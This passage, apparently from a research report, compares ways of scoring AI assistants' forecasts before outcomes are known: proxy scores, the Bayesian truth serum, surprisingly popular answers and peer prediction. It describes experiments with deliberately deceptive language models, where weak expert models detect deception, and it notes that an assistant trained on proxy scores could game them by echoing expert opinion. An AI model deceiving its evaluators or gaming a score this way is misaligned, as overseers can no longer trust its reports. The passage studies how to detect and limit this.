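Witkowski and colleagues use an adjusted average that pushes the crowd's mean, *m*, towards 0 or 1:

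*c* = *m*² / [*m*² + (1 − *m*)²].

This adjustment produced some of the most accurate combined forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world events. But if the experts have overlooked something, it makes their forecast worse. It would turn their 30% into 16%, even further from the assistant's 63%.

Despite this, proxy scores are good at identifying accurate forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 people from the Good Judgment Project and randomly divided the questions each had answered into two halves. Proxy scores on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with actual accuracy on the other half. The correlation was only somewhat higher, at 0.74, for real Brier scores, which require the outcomes. It was 0.52 even for proxy scores based on each person's first forecast, compared with 0.27 for tests of reasoning ability.

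A crowd's forecast can sometimes be a better standard than the outcome because it removes some of the luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, but only 0.0004 against a crowd forecast of 68%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this approach in simulations and in a study of 894 people, and found that comparing forecasters with each other measured skill more efficiently than comparing their forecasts with outcomes. This would help a laboratory that has only a few dozen claims to score.

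These results depend on forecasters having no reason to copy the crowd. The Good Judgment Project ranked people by their accuracy on real outcomes, so their closeness to the crowd was a side effect of being well informed. An AI developer could easily break this condition by training an assistant on proxy scores. The assistant could then get a perfect score by learning to repeat expert opinion, and the score would no longer measure its skill. Witkowski and colleagues left the effect of such incentives for later experiments.

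Atanasov and Himmelstein describe another measure, the contribution score, that does reward unusual evidence. It measures how much the crowd's average forecast improves when one person's forecast is added. If nineteen experts say 30% and an assistant says 80%, the average rises from 30% to 32.5%. If the claim turns out true, the crowd's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.46. The assistant gets credit for that improvement, while a twentieth expert who also said 30% would get none. But the score can't be calculated without an outcome, so the laboratory could use it only once verdicts or experimental results arrive.

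### Answers more common than people predicted

A simple vote favours popular answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people expected. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share).

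Suppose 100 experts say whether the training method will work or fail on more capable models. Thirty say "fails", but the average prediction was that only 15% would. Using natural logarithms, the 30 who said "fails" each score log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and the 70 who said "works" each score log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, where a higher score is better.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicted the 30–70 split and −0.15 for someone who predicted 10–90. The full formula uses the geometric mean of people's predictions, which is found by multiplying them together and taking a root.

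Honest answers tend to score well because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. An expert who has seen signs of failure will suspect that some colleagues have seen them too. She therefore expects "fails" to be more common than the group predicts, even if she knows she is in the minority. Prelec proves that truthful answers have the best expected score if the group is very large and its members start from the same background beliefs. To score confidence this way, the laboratory could offer bands, such as 60–80%, as answers.

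Comparing how common an answer is with how common people expected it to be can also help find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered. "No" was therefore more common than predicted, so choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer gave the right result. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

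Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most instructive for an expert panel. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. In the same way, safety researchers who all know that most new methods disappoint could vote down a new method despite good evidence that it is an exception.

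Of the methods here, the truth serum handles private evidence best, provided that several people have it. It is little help to an assistant that is the only one to have found a flaw. If respondents predict that 2% will say "fails" and the assistant is the only one of 100 to say it, the assistant scores log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The laboratory couldn't solve this by asking many copies of the assistant, because that would make its answer surprisingly common whether or not it was right.

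### Predicting other models' answers

The truth serum needs a large group of respondents. Peer prediction can work with a few AI models, and scores each model's answer by how much it helps someone predict another model's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method for language models using three roles:

- The source is the model being scored.
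- The target is another model that has answered the same question.
- The expert is a third model, often a much weaker one, that estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target. In practice the expert predicts whole answers of several hundred words, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final yes or no.

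Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, in which no model gains by being the only one to lie, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers relate to one another (a shared prior). That is unrealistic for models with different training data, so a second proof allows these beliefs to differ. It shows that honesty is still approximately the best policy if the participants and experts are large, representative samples of the same population and their disagreements are not too extreme.

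The experiments used more than 37,000 questions with known answers and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. All of these models are far weaker than today's best. Larger models generally got higher scores. In one test, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers that scored well on peer prediction. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

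Peer prediction also detected deception better as the gap between the participants and the expert grew. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. Testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps a great deal and dishonest testimony does obvious damage.

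This would be useful to a laboratory whose assistant is more knowledgeable than any available judge, but the results varied widely. One expert scored the honest version of a model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions. In another pairing, the honest version scored higher on only 44%, which is worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing experts by testing them on a small set of questions with known answers.

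The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, roughly zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start with more similar beliefs about scientific subjects. Many claims in AI safety lack agreed methods of reasoning, so the scoring method's success in mathematics may not predict how well it works for them.

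Peer prediction can reward a model for knowing more than the others. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong, and explaining this in an answer helps the expert predict their mistakes. But the reward is for helping the expert predict the target, so the assistant can lose points for describing a flaw the target has never considered. The expert may wrongly expect the target to mention it too.

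### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 participants judge the new training method, and 99 of them rely on the same faulty test for deception. Those 99 give the method a 10% chance of failing. The other participant, an assistant that has noticed the fault, gives it an 80% chance of failing, and the method fails. For the truth serum, assume participants predicted that 98% would say "works". For peer prediction, assume the expert is initially 90% sure that the target will say "works", and would be 95% sure after reading an answer that agrees, or 70% sure after reading the assistant's.

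| Method | Score for the shared mistake | Score for the correct assistant | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | 0 | 0.49 | Lower |
| Proxy scoring, unadjusted average | About 0 | About 0.49 | Lower |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.01 | −0.69 | Higher |
| Peer prediction | 0.05 | −0.25 | Higher |
| Brier score after the method fails | 0.81 | 0.04 | Lower |

Every method that relies on current answers ranks the assistant below the people who are wrong. Surrogate scoring rules have the same weakness, since they estimate error rates from disagreements and here almost everyone agrees. Prelec and colleagues accept that when the available evidence is misleading, their method finds the answer that best fits that evidence. They suggest making this explicit in the question by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

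The proofs don't solve the problem of shared error. Karger and colleagues justify reciprocal scoring with a model in which each forecaster's evidence is centred on the truth, which excludes shared error by assumption. Qiu and colleagues' proofs concern whether AI models report what they believe, so honest models that share a false belief can all score well.

The methods differ more when a minority of participants know better, and only the truth serum favours that minority. If 25 of the 100 notice the faulty test and people predicted that only 10 would say "fails", the truth serum gives the 25 a score of 0.92 and everyone else −0.18. The 25 have no effect on reciprocal scoring, because the median forecast is still 10%. Under proxy scoring the average rises to 27.5%, so the minority receives a penalty of 0.28 and the majority only 0.03.

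The result of peer prediction can depend on the choice of expert. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were told to deceive. With one expert model, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller one, honest answers still scored better when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Deliberate lies are probably easier to detect than the sincere mistakes that models often share.

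### Checking interim scores against verdicts

The laboratory can compute several of these interim scores in 2026, store them with the sealed probabilities, and check later how good each one was. One-year verdicts are a weak test because they will mostly match the 2026 opinions that the interim scores are based on. Experimental results and the three- and six-year verdicts are more informative.

The laboratory should also use different claims for the interim scores and the verdict scores. Otherwise, one unusual claim could affect both and make them appear to agree. Himmelstein and colleagues had only 11 questions, so they split them into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways and checked how well proxy scores on one group predicted accuracy on the other. Atanasov and Himmelstein report an average correlation of about 0.43. To judge that correlation, the laboratory needs to know how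 well verdict scores on half of the claims predict verdict scores on the rest. In the Good Judgment data, that benchmark was 0.74, and proxy scores reached 0.60.

Correlations like these are calculated across many forecasters, but a laboratory may have only a few AI assistants. With 20 assistants, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.8. Asking human forecasters to judge the same claims would narrow that range, but the result might not hold for AI systems.

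Even a strong correlation could hide the most important failure, which is that the proxy score penalizes an assistant for being more accurate than the experts. Suppose one assistant repeats the experts' forecasts on all 100 claims. Another matches them on 80 but gives 80% on the other 20, where the experts give 30%. The first has a perfect proxy score of 0, and the second averages 0.05. If the panel eventually upholds 15 of the 20 disputed claims, the first assistant's Brier score on them is 0.39 and the second's is 0.19, so the assistant with the better proxy score was less accurate. It would have been more accurate if the panel had upheld fewer than 11. The laboratory should therefore report results separately for claims where the assistant and the experts differed widely, and settle as many of those as it can by experiment, in case the panel still shares the experts' mistake.

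An interim score that passes these checks could help the laboratory reject careless assistants without waiting six years. If the developer then trains assistants on that score, the earlier checks no longer apply, because they measured assistants that hadn't been trained to match the crowd. The laboratory would have to repeat the checks on the new assistants, with new claims and new verdicts.
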